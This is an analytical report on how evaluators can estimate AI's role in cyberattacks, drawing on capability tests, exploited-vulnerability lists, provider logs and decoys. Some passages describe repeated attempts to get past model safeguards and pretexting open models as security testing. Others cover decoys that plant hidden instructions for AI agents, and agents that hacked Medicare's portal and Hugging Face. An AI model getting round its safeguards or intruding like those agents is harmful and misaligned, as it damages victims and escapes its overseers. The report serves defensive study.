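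Newer models have extended these abilities, though unevenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Mythos 5, released in June, as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. It also cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of these benchmarks. In November Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

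OpenAI's models made a larger jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test of zero-day discovery in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve. A model that fails at one level may still solve some challenges at a higher one.

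### What attackers could find with the same model

Defenders discovered nearly all of these flaws, but the finds are still evidence of what attackers could do. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker with Mythos Preview, a similar budget and similar skill at using it could presumably have found many of the flaws that Mozilla did. An attacker may need only one or two flaws, while Mozilla has to fix every serious one. Flaws also stay exploitable for a while after they are found. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had disclosed.

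The inference assumes that attackers have equal access to models, but they often don't. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 Project Glasswing partners, then added around 150 organisations that met its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download, narrow this gap. The Decoder reports that one of them, GLM-5.2, matched on AISI's cyber tasks a closed model released about four months earlier. In early 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If a four-month lag held for Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded a similar model by August 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because the comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

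Attackers with access to a leading model may still not get its full help. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, though, and repeated tries would give OpenAI more chances to notice the account. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so its results apply to attackers who have removed or evaded them, while RAND's apply to attackers who still face them.

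Many defenders also have the advantage of access to source code. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Outsiders usually can't read such code. An attacker targeting commercial software that customers install may have only the compiled program, and has to reconstruct what it does before looking for mistakes. Models can do some of this reconstruction, and AISI's shorter tasks include it, but the rate at which models find bugs in readable code is probably higher than the rate for closed products. The inference from Glasswing is therefore strongest for open-source software and weaker for network equipment like Cisco's, which matters because espionage groups concentrate on such equipment.

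An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a reliable exploit. The OpenBSD flaw could crash a machine, which is of little use to a spy who wants to stay inside. Mythos Preview built a more useful exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. It could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so an attacker's fake bank site would look genuine. ExploitBench measures this step by giving a model a vulnerability and asking for a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on this test, according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so the step no longer limits the best models for the kinds of flaw in the benchmark. But a real target may run a different version or an unusual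 configuration, and an exploit that fails there can crash the system and alert its owner.

The biggest difference between these tests and secret operations is that nobody in the tests is trying to catch the attacker. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team to detect and respond to intruders, and AISI's earlier ranges didn't penalise models for setting off alerts. A model could therefore try hundreds of things, many of them noisy, and still score a full success. The same behaviour could get a spy thrown out of a real network within an hour. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although they expect such tests to cost much more and the results to depend on how good the defenders are. The expense would be worthwhile for an evaluator interested in hidden attacks, because only a test with defenders can measure whether AI changes the probability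 of detection.

### Capability available and capability used

A controlled test can establish at most what some model could do under stated conditions by a certain date. This is sometimes enough to rule out a major role for AI in an attack. Because no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, the attackers who exploited the Cisco flaw in 2023 almost certainly didn't leave the hard parts to a model, though they might have used one for smaller jobs such as writing scripts. Any estimate that credits AI with complex autonomous attacks in 2023 is therefore very hard to defend.

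For recent models, a success sets a lower limit on capability. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because models might achieve more with a better set-up or a larger budget. Failures are weaker evidence of an upper limit. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompts. A failure is stronger evidence if skilled testers have tried several approaches with a generous budget and no safeguards. Even then, the result applies only to the models they tested, and an intelligence service could have a better one.

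These results don't show how much attackers do with the capability, so a tenfold increase in the discovery of flaws doesn't imply a tenfold increase in attacks. Suppose a group spends a fifth of its budget on finding flaws and the rest on exploits, staff and running operations. Even if AI made finding flaws free, the same budget would pay for only 25% more operations. A model that could also carry out the intrusions might cut costs much further, but the group would still need targets worth attacking and people to use what it stole.

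The attacks the NCSC has seen in real incidents look less advanced than those in the tests. In late November it reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were faster and spent less, partly because they could use cheap open models, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A week later AISI announced that two models could get through a hardened network on their own. Perhaps attackers didn't yet have such models, or didn't need them while they could still exploit familiar weaknesses. The NCSC's description also covers only attacks that organisations noticed and reported.

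## Counting the attacks that come to light

Organisations that notice an attack often report which flaw the attacker used, and several groups collect these reports into lists. A change in what attackers can do should change the lists in some way. But the numbers also change when more people report attacks, or when one of the groups measures from a different date, and either can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

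### How a flaw gets onto a list

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the best-known list of flaws that have been attacked. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) suggests that CISA probably accepts evidence only from a restricted set of trusted sources. A listing is therefore strong evidence that somebody attacked the flaw, but a flaw's absence from the list is only weak evidence that nobody did. CISA doesn't record whether attacks began before there was a fix.

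VulnCheck's list is about three times as long. It combines reports from many organisations with attacks VulnCheck sees on its own decoys, which are real vulnerable machines connected to the internet. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the company added 495 flaws between January and June, and 79 sources were the first to report an attack on at least one of them. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first for 70 flaws and CISA for 19.

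Even the longer list of exploited flaws is incomplete. In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) compared several such lists in March. CISA's had 1,536 flaws, VulnCheck's had 4,621, and VulnDB, the commercial database that Jericho works on, had 6,810. More than 800 of the exploited flaws in VulnDB have no CVE, so a search that starts from the public CVE catalogue will miss them.

A list of exploited flaws can grow without any change in attackers' behaviour. The number of flaws on VulnCheck's list rose sharply from 2024, at about the time that Patchstack and two similar companies began assigning large numbers of CVEs to flaws in WordPress plugins. Attackers may have been breaking into the same kinds of plugin for years, but many of the flaws they used had no CVE and so were not listed. Language models were improving quickly in the same period, so an evaluator who saw only the totals could easily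 have credited the rise to AI.

Google's yearly count is narrower because it includes only zero-days. Charrier and colleagues combine Google's investigations with outside reports they consider reliable. They counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. An older spreadsheet that Google Project Zero compiled from public sources shows a new exploit every 17 days on average, or about 21 a year. The difference could come from more attacks, more people looking for them, or both.

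The details of the count are just as hard to interpret. Browser zero-days fell to less than 10% of the 2025 total, and Charrier and colleagues suggest this is because browsers have become harder to attack and attackers have become better at hiding. Zero-days in phone operating systems rose from 9 to 15, partly because researchers recovered more complete attack chains. Several chains used three or more flaws, so one operation could add three to the count.

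### Growth in 2026

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group looked for signs of AI in the data up to August (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026). Monthly vulnerability disclosures had doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Markovic, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026).

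Zero-days explain less than half of the increase in exploited flaws. The monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Flaws that attackers first used after a fix came out therefore rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month. August had 22 zero-days, and without it the year's monthly average for zero-days would have been about nine, hardly more than in 2025.

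Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches. A patch shows which code the vendor changed, so a skilled reader can work out what was wrong and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Lists record this kind of uplift best, because the flaw is already public and the attackers have little reason to be discreet. The flaws they use are also getting more serious. By Google's ratings, attackers exploited 28 high-risk flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month.

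Other lists show much smaller increases than Google's, whose monthly average rose by about 70%. VulnCheck added 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. CISA added 146, up 11% from 132 a year earlier, according to a mid-year review by the security company Forescout.

The lists differ partly because Google's 141 flaws were all both disclosed and exploited in the period, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, while the other two lists include old flaws that attackers have only now started exploiting. That can't fully explain the difference, because VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked soon after publication was also flat. Google's figures also include July and August, which VulnCheck's don't, and Google has its own sources. Until somebody reconciles the lists, the growth in recorded exploitation could be anything from about 10% to 70%.

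Some analysts divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. VulnCheck's ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, as the volume of new CVEs rose by 45% in six months. The fall isn't reassuring, because it comes from growth in the denominator. More organisations can now issue CVEs, and defenders' AI is finding flaws that attackers may never want to exploit. The ratio would halve if defenders published twice as many flaws and attackers carried on as before.

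### Flaws credited to AI

VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws that people had publicly credited to AI and found 14 of them (1.3%) on its exploited list. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from scanning open-source code with Mythos Preview. VulnCheck traced 126 published CVEs to those findings and could confirm attacks on one. It concluded that AI-assisted discovery had a real but modest effect and had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

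VulnCheck compares the 1.3% with 1.4% for all flaws, but the 1.4% counts every flaw that joined the list, including some published many years ago. A fairer comparison would use flaws of the same age. About 200 of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026, or 0.6%, joined VulnCheck's list within 31 days. If most of the AI-credited flaws are recent too, attackers may have exploited them more often than usual. That would make sense, since Google found that 50% of likely AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of others. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers using AI to examine critical software.

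Most of the 23,019 findings were still waiting for somebody to check or disclose them, so the drop to 126 CVEs isn't evidence about attackers. A finding without a CVE can't appear on the exploited list, so the relevant rate is one exploited CVE out of 126, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4%.

The main problem is that only disclosed flaws are credited to AI, so even a larger sample would leave out the ones attackers stockpile. If attackers had used AI to find 10,000 flaws that spring and had secretly exploited 50 of them, VulnCheck would still have counted 14 out of 1,061. AI is credited inconsistently even for flaws that defenders find, and Markovic reports that CVE records have no standard label for it.

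The 14 cases do provide some evidence on whether defenders' discoveries help attackers. An AI agent made by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and within four days of its disclosure Google saw a group of attackers exploiting it. Five more groups followed within the week. Such cases are rare so far, and VulnCheck's data support the limited conclusion that publishing AI-found flaws hasn't led to a wave of attacks on them.

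### How quickly attackers strike

Time-to-exploit is the gap between a flaw's publication and the first known attack on it. The gap is negative when the attack comes before publication. If AI helps attackers build exploits, the gap should shrink.

VulnCheck found that 23% of the flaws it listed in the first half of 2026 had been attacked by the day their CVE was published, down from 29% in 2025. The median gap between publication and attack fell from 120 days to 80. The Zero Day Clock, a website that many well-known security experts have endorsed, showed much faster exploitation. On 23 July it gave a mean time to exploit of minus eight hours and a zero-day rate above 80% (Geenens, 2026, *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*). By 21 August the mean was minus 23 hours (Gerlach, 2026, *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*).

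| Source | Flaws included | Attacked by publication day | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaton | CISA's list, all years | 13% | 272 days |
| VulnCheck | Listed in the first half of 2026 | 23% | 80 days |
| Zero Day Clock, May 2026 | CVE number from 2026 | 68% | 0 days |
| Zero Day Clock, September 2026 | Listed in the latest half-year shown | 28% | not given |

The top row comes from Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*. Most of the disagreement comes from which flaws each source includes. VulnCheck takes all the flaws that joined its list in a given period, and 30% of those in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year. Zero Day Clock grouped flaws by the year in their CVE number, according to its *Methodology*. In July 2026 a flaw numbered 2026 could hardly have been public for more than seven months, so that group did not yet include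 flaws exploited long after they became public. The Clock's rate was four in five of the 2026-numbered flaws that anyone had listed by July, but Geenens took it to mean that four in five exploits detected in the wild target unknown flaws.

VulnCheck's data show how strong this effect is. Of its 495 flaws, 116 came under attack by publication day and another 75 within the next 31 days. If an analyst kept only those 191, 61% would be zero-days by the Clock's definition and the median gap would fall from 80 days to zero or less, even though attackers had done nothing differently.

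The same effect exaggerates the Clock's long-term trend. Its median falls from 771 days for flaws with 2018 ID numbers to zero for those from 2025, but slow cases have had eight years to appear in the 2018 group. The 2026 group had only 44 flaws in the May table. The September version of Zero Day Clock also counts flaws by the date of listing. By that count, 134 of 485 flaws (28%) were zero-days, which is close to VulnCheck's figure.

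Different definitions explain much of the remaining gap between counts. If a vendor releases a patch on 1 March, an attacker exploits the flaw on 5 March and the CVE appears on 10 March, Google wouldn't count the flaw as a zero-day, because a patch was already public. The Clock's method would include it, because it measures from the CVE. Jericho, who thinks such errors are frequent, notes that the Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. Google counted 78 that year. The same difference appears in the first half of 2026, when Forescout counted 54 zero-days and VulnCheck counted 116 flaws attacked on or before publication day.

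The Clock and VulnCheck also group attacks on the day of publication with earlier ones. Records usually give a date without a time, so it is often impossible to tell whether the attack or the publication came first. runZero's *KEVology* describes a flaw whose CVE, CISA listing and public exploit tool all appeared on the same day.

The date of the attack is uncertain too. CISA gives the date it listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, CISA started the list in November 2021, so a flaw from 2015 could show a gap of at least six years even if attackers had used it immediately. Heaton's median of 272 days therefore partly reflects how long CISA took to list flaws. VulnCheck's published code also subtracts the CVE date from the date of listing. None of these sources measures how long an attacker needed to build an exploit, which AI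 would be most likely to shorten.

### Correcting for delay

The simplest way to compare recent flaws with old ones is to observe both for the same length of time. VulnCheck counted the flaws that joined its list within 31 days of publication and got about 200 for the first half of 2026, against 196 and 194 for the comparable groups of 2024 and 2025. This count is better evidence on speed than the 80-day median or the Clock's negative mean, and it shows no acceleration in early attacks. But it doesn't cover later attacks or show whether attackers now strike on day 2 or day 30.

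An evaluator can estimate the eventual total from past delays. About 39% of the flaws VulnCheck listed in early 2026 had joined the list within 31 days of publication. If the same share holds for the flaws published in those months, the count of 200 will eventually grow to 200 ÷ 0.39, or about 510. But if AI has made attackers faster, so that 60% of the flaws they will ever use now reach the list in the first month, the total will be only about 330. This correction works well when delays are stable, but AI may be changing them.

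Zero-day counts have a longer delay, because nobody can count an attack before discovering it. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș measured this delay by searching old records from 11 million computers for traces of exploits used before the flaws became public. The 18 zero-day attacks they measured had lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of eight months.

Those durations are a problem for the Clock, which discards any flaw whose recorded attack came more than 180 days before its CVE. The rule is meant to remove errors from CVEs assigned long after the event, and its stated basis is that real campaigns typically start 30 to 90 days before publication. But at least half of the attacks that Bilge and Dumitraș measured lasted longer than 180 days. The rule would also discard the Cisco flaw, which attackers used for more than two years, if its record gave the true date of the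 first attack.

Long delays also make a sudden increase look small at first. Suppose half of the zero-day attacks still hidden come to light every eight months, which matches the median in the 2012 study, and attackers launch twice as many from January 2026. Google counts a zero-day in the year it is disclosed. Its count for the first eight months of 2026 would rise by only about 28%, because most of the additional attacks would still be secret. In 2027 the count would be 78% above the old level.

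Google's monthly average of zero-days rose by about 38%, from 8 to 11. Given the delay, attackers may have more than doubled the rate at which they start zero-day attacks. The rise could instead come from defenders exposing old attacks sooner, since they now find far more flaws. In that case, the count would rise for a while even if attackers started no more attacks than before. The start dates of the attacks would help distinguish the two explanations. If most of the newly discovered attacks began in 2024 or 2025, faster discovery is the better explanation.

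Searching old records could supply some of those dates, but only for flaws that are no longer secret, because analysts have to know what an exploit looks like before they can search for it. The computers must also have kept records, which excludes most routers and firewalls.

### Estimating what the lists missed

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate animal populations they can't count directly. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same method can be used to estimate the total number of exploited flaws, with two lists of exploited flaws in place of the two catches.

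Let *N* be the unknown number of flaws that attackers used. One list has *a* of them, another has *b*, and *m* are on both. If being on one list makes a flaw neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the share of the second list that the first also caught should equal the first list's share of everything:

*m ÷ b = a ÷ N, so N = a × b ÷ m*

VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. It saw 61 of them used in attacks on its decoys, and says that 12 "of these" are on CISA's list. "These" must mean the 61, because CISA was the first to report 19 of the 495. CISA added 146 flaws in the same months, so the estimate is 61 × 146 ÷ 12, or about 742 exploited flaws. Taken at face value, this means VulnCheck's 495 are two-thirds of the total and about 250 flaws are missing.

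The estimate is imprecise even if every assumption holds, because it depends on an overlap of only 12. By chance, the overlap could easily have been 8 or 16, which would give estimates of 1,113 or 557.

The two lists also don't cover the same population. The 61 are flaws that VulnCheck listed for the first time in 2026. CISA's 146 can include flaws that VulnCheck had listed in earlier years, which couldn't be among the 61 even if attackers often tried them on the decoys. Forescout reports that 46% of CISA's additions, or about 67, had CVEs from before 2026. Some of these were probably new to VulnCheck as well. If none were, only 79 of CISA's flaws would be comparable, and the estimate would drop to 61 × 79 ÷ 12, or about 402. The total can't be that low, because VulnCheck had already listed 495. An evaluator with both full lists could fix this by matching the entries and keeping only flaws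 that were new to both.

The assumption that the lists are independent would be harder to fix. Attackers who use a flaw against thousands of targets are likely to hit both a decoy and somebody who reports to CISA, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But the decoys also catch attacks on products that CISA covers less. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and neither is on CISA's list. The estimate is too high when gaps like this reduce the overlap. Nobody knows which error is larger, so 742 isn't a lower limit.

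Quiet attacks don't affect the calculation. Suppose spies also used 1,000 other flaws, each against a handful of embassies, and neither CISA nor any decoy detected any of them. The figures 61, 146 and 12 would be the same, so the estimate would still be 742. The method can only count flaws that had some chance of getting onto each list, which means flaws used widely enough to reach a random machine on the internet.

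The internet-facing decoys in the Zero Day Clock's data have recorded attacks on only about a quarter of all known-exploited flaws. They have recorded attacks on 45% of those in network devices, but only 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple's products. Yet operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 zero-days Google counted in 2025, and many of the exploits that spyware vendors sell are for phones.

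An evaluator should therefore do the calculation separately for each type of product. For network devices, two well-matched lists might give a useful estimate of widespread attacks. For phones, the overlap would probably be zero, so the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. A single calculation for all products would hide that failure, because the overlap from network devices and website software would still produce a plausible total.

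## Finding AI's part in an attack

Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't show which ones involved AI. A victim's records may contain a login, some copied files and a foreign IP address, and these can look much the same whether a person or a model chose the commands. Evidence of AI's role comes mainly from the companies that run the models, from traces in attackers' code and behaviour, and from decoys built to recognise AI agents.

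### What the provider sees

When an attacker uses a hosted model such as Claude or Gemini, every prompt and answer passes through the provider's computers. If the model is working as an agent, the commands it issues and the results it gets back do too. The provider can therefore see what the attacker asked for and how much of the work the model did.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to the Chinese state. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few of their targets, according to Greig. Anthropic could see the whole campaign, whereas each victim could have seen only its own part. The 80 to 90% figure doesn't measure uplift, because a larger team might have carried out the same attacks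 by hand.

Logs can also reveal work that hasn't led to an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that asked Gemini to help find flaws in TP-Link router software, and a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks APT45's resulting arsenal would be impractical to manage without AI. Logs are one of the few places where exploits held in reserve might show up. But a provider who sees someone working on an exploit often can't tell whether it worked or whether anyone used it.

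Attackers may also use more than one provider. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign against Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, that used both OpenAI's models and Claude. Each company's logs would cover only part of such a campaign, and an evaluator who added up their reports could count it twice.

Outsiders usually learn what is in the logs only if the provider tells them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was misbehaving rather than being misused by a criminal, but evaluators face the same problem in both cases. Any list of AI attacks the government had compiled in August would have omitted the breach, and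 it might never have appeared on any list if OpenAI had kept quiet.

AI providers sometimes let outsiders investigate an attack. After OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI could redact the report but removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text mentions it. Evaluators without such access have to rely on what providers choose to publish.

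### A year of banned accounts

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 broad tactics. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

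| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare their tools, and few used it to find their way around a network they had broken into. But Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail to identify the techniques, so they aren't a random sample of attackers, or even of the accounts Anthropic banned. The low figure for moving between machines could mean that attackers seldom wanted this help, that they got it from another model, or that Anthropic banned many of them before they reached that stage.

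Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the user posed, 35 for how much the model could contribute, and 30 for the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

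The scores are weak evidence for that. Guru and colleagues explain that a score shows how concerning a case of misuse is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and their analysis has no comparison group of attackers without AI. The change in what people asked for is a little more informative. Observations of capability development fell by 12%, while observations of account discovery rose by 8.9%. Account discovery usually means the attacker already has some access.

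The ATT&CK catalogue also has no entry for an AI that carries out the steps of an attack and decides what to do next. Claude did both in the 30-target campaign, and this set the group behind it apart. The group got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk. An evaluator who measured AI's contribution by counting techniques would have classed this campaign as ordinary.

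### Models that leave no provider log

When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, the prompts and answers stay there, so the developer has no logs to search and no account to ban. Some people instead rent access to a copy hosted by another company. That company may keep records, but it may not look for misuse or share what it finds.

If an attack needed an ability that only the newest closed models had, one of a few companies should have a record of it in its logs, unless the attacker had an equally good private model. But in AISI's comparison, open models were only about four months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Once open models catch up, an attacker can use one without leaving a record with those companies, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

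Many attackers don't seem to need the newest models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free tool that lets AI agents carry out most stages of an intrusion. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its users connect one. Attackers' installations most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and capable and showed no observable guardrails when users presented the work as security testing. American providers' logs would contain no record of attacks that used these Chinese models.

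A shift towards such models can hide growth in the number of attackers using AI. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI in one year, 800 of them through closed providers that notice all misuse. The next year 2,000 attackers use AI, but still only 800 through those providers. The providers would report no change although the number of attackers using AI had doubled. To correct for this, an evaluator needs to estimate the share of these attackers who use closed providers, based on evidence the providers don't hold.

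### The zero-day in the Python script

Some of that evidence is in attackers' code. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Google's analysts found it among exploits associated with a plan by prominent criminals, working together, to attack many targets at once. The exploit was a Python script that worked against a popular open-source tool, which Google didn't name, that administrators use to manage systems through a web browser.

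The flaw was in the tool's two-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. A developer had assumed that some part of the process could be trusted and hard-coded an exception to the rule that everyone must pass the second check. An attacker could use this exception to skip the check, but still needed a valid username and password.

Google's analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The script had detailed help menus, textbook formatting and many explanatory comments like those in a programming tutorial. It also included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The score is probably the most telling sign, because people normally assign one after a flaw has been reported, and a criminal has little reason to invent one for a secret flaw. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini,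 and it didn't identify another.

These signs are better evidence that a model wrote the script than that it found the flaw. A person could have found the exception by reading the code and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit. Google points out that the usual automated tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, and tend to miss contradictions in a program's logic, which language models are good at finding. That makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but human reviewers find logic errors too.

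Google told the vendor, which issued a fix, and the mass attack apparently never happened. Google says its discovery may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE reports that mistakes in the attackers' implementation probably interfered with it. Google hasn't disclosed how it learned of the plan. Greig reports that Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said there were "good reasons" for withholding further details. SC Media reports that it is unclear when the attackers created the exploit. Without a date, an evaluator can't match the exploit to a generation of models.

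The attackers were careless to leave these signs, since neither the flaw nor the attack required an invented score or enough comments for a tutorial. The analysts could assess the signs only because they had obtained the script. Cases like this therefore give a minimum for the number of zero-days that attackers have developed with AI, but don't show how much higher the true number is. Hultquist argued that if criminals are doing this, well-resourced states probably are too. That is a reasonable inference from what the models can do, but it doesn't identify any more cases.

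The floor is also a minimum for AI's involvement in attacks, which is different from uplift. Many programmers now use AI for routine code, and an expert who had already found a flaw might use a chatbot to save a few hours of typing. The script would look just as machine-written as one from a novice who could not have carried out the attack without the model.

### When attackers expose their tools

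Investigators have stronger evidence of AI's part in an attack when they recover the AI system itself. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an exposed server revealed the framework that Google described in November as autonomously turning flaws into attacks. The server held a program called exploit_agent, which compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. A Russian comment in one configuration file labelled the keys to the AI models "for auto-exploitation". The program was connected to several leading models and to some that ran locally, so a search of every provider's logs would still have missed part of its work.

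Other recoveries also depended on something the attacker left behind. SiliconANGLE describes a case from Google's September report in which investigators from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, traced a break-in to an attacker who had combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agent. In another campaign, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model and the software around it because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs. Investigators can learn from such evidence in detail what the AI did and what a person did, but they can learn little about how common such set-ups are, because nobody knows what share of attackers make these mistakes.

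Without the attacker's files, investigators have to judge from behaviour. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of an AI agent. Speed alone isn't conclusive, because ordinary scripts are fast too, but an agent can read an error message and try something different seconds later, which a script usually can't do unless it was written to. Some ARTEX attacks are easier to recognise because the label the software sends with its requests contains the word "artex".

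The victims and the firms they hire hold most of these records, and they may never look for AI, since they can repair a network without knowing who or what chose the commands. AI's part is also easier to recognise from behaviour in some attacks than in others. Google says current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, with some intrusions reaching privileged access in under three hours. An investigator would find it much harder to recognise AI's part if a model only helped a spy find one flaw, because that work would have ended before the victim's records began.

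### Decoys that test for AI

Defenders can build a decoy system that prompts an AI agent to behave differently from a person or an ordinary script. This gives them some control over what they observe, so they don't have to wait for an attacker to make a mistake.

The first decoys of this kind appeared in late 2024. One imitated a vulnerable server and included hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore. It also measured how quickly the visitor responded, to separate models from people. *Hunting for AI Hackers* reports that it recorded 7,584,034 attempts in three months. Seven visitors passed only the hidden-instruction test and were counted as potential AI agents, while one passed both tests and was counted as a confirmed one.

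With so much traffic, even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in 100,000, it would produce about 76 false alarms in that trial, far more than the eight visitors actually flagged. Using two tests makes the confirmed case more convincing but also makes real agents easier to miss. The test also depends on the model obeying the hidden instructions, and developers increasingly train models to resist them. A low count from such a decoy could therefore mean either that there are few AI attackers or that their models were trained to ignore the instructions.

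A newer design doesn't need the agent to obey anything. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require something informative, such as a written record of a change, before releasing what the attacker wants, such as a password. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, so the researchers compared the text with samples from known models. Some services also asked the agent to name its model. Together these methods picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. Other probes, such as measuring how long an agent waits for a slow reply, identified which of four candidate programs was controlling the agent in 92% of runs.

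This method could supply the evidence that providers' logs lack, because it uses what reaches the target and doesn't need a provider's help. If decoys showed that 60% of AI agents ran on open models, an evaluator could begin to correct the providers' counts. But Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that they ran themselves, and their method matches an agent's writing to the closest of 15 known models, so it would misidentify an agent running on any other model. The method also assumes that the attacker is an AI agent, so a decoy on the open internet would first have to separate agents from millions of ordinary visits.

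Some decoys record even more, because attackers run their own AI through them, which gives the decoy's operator something close to an AI provider's log of those sessions. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who sent their AI work through decoys they took for someone else's unprotected AI service. One was running five agents this way after using up its paid credits. Another accidentally sent a live session of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, through a decoy and exposed the scanner it was building.

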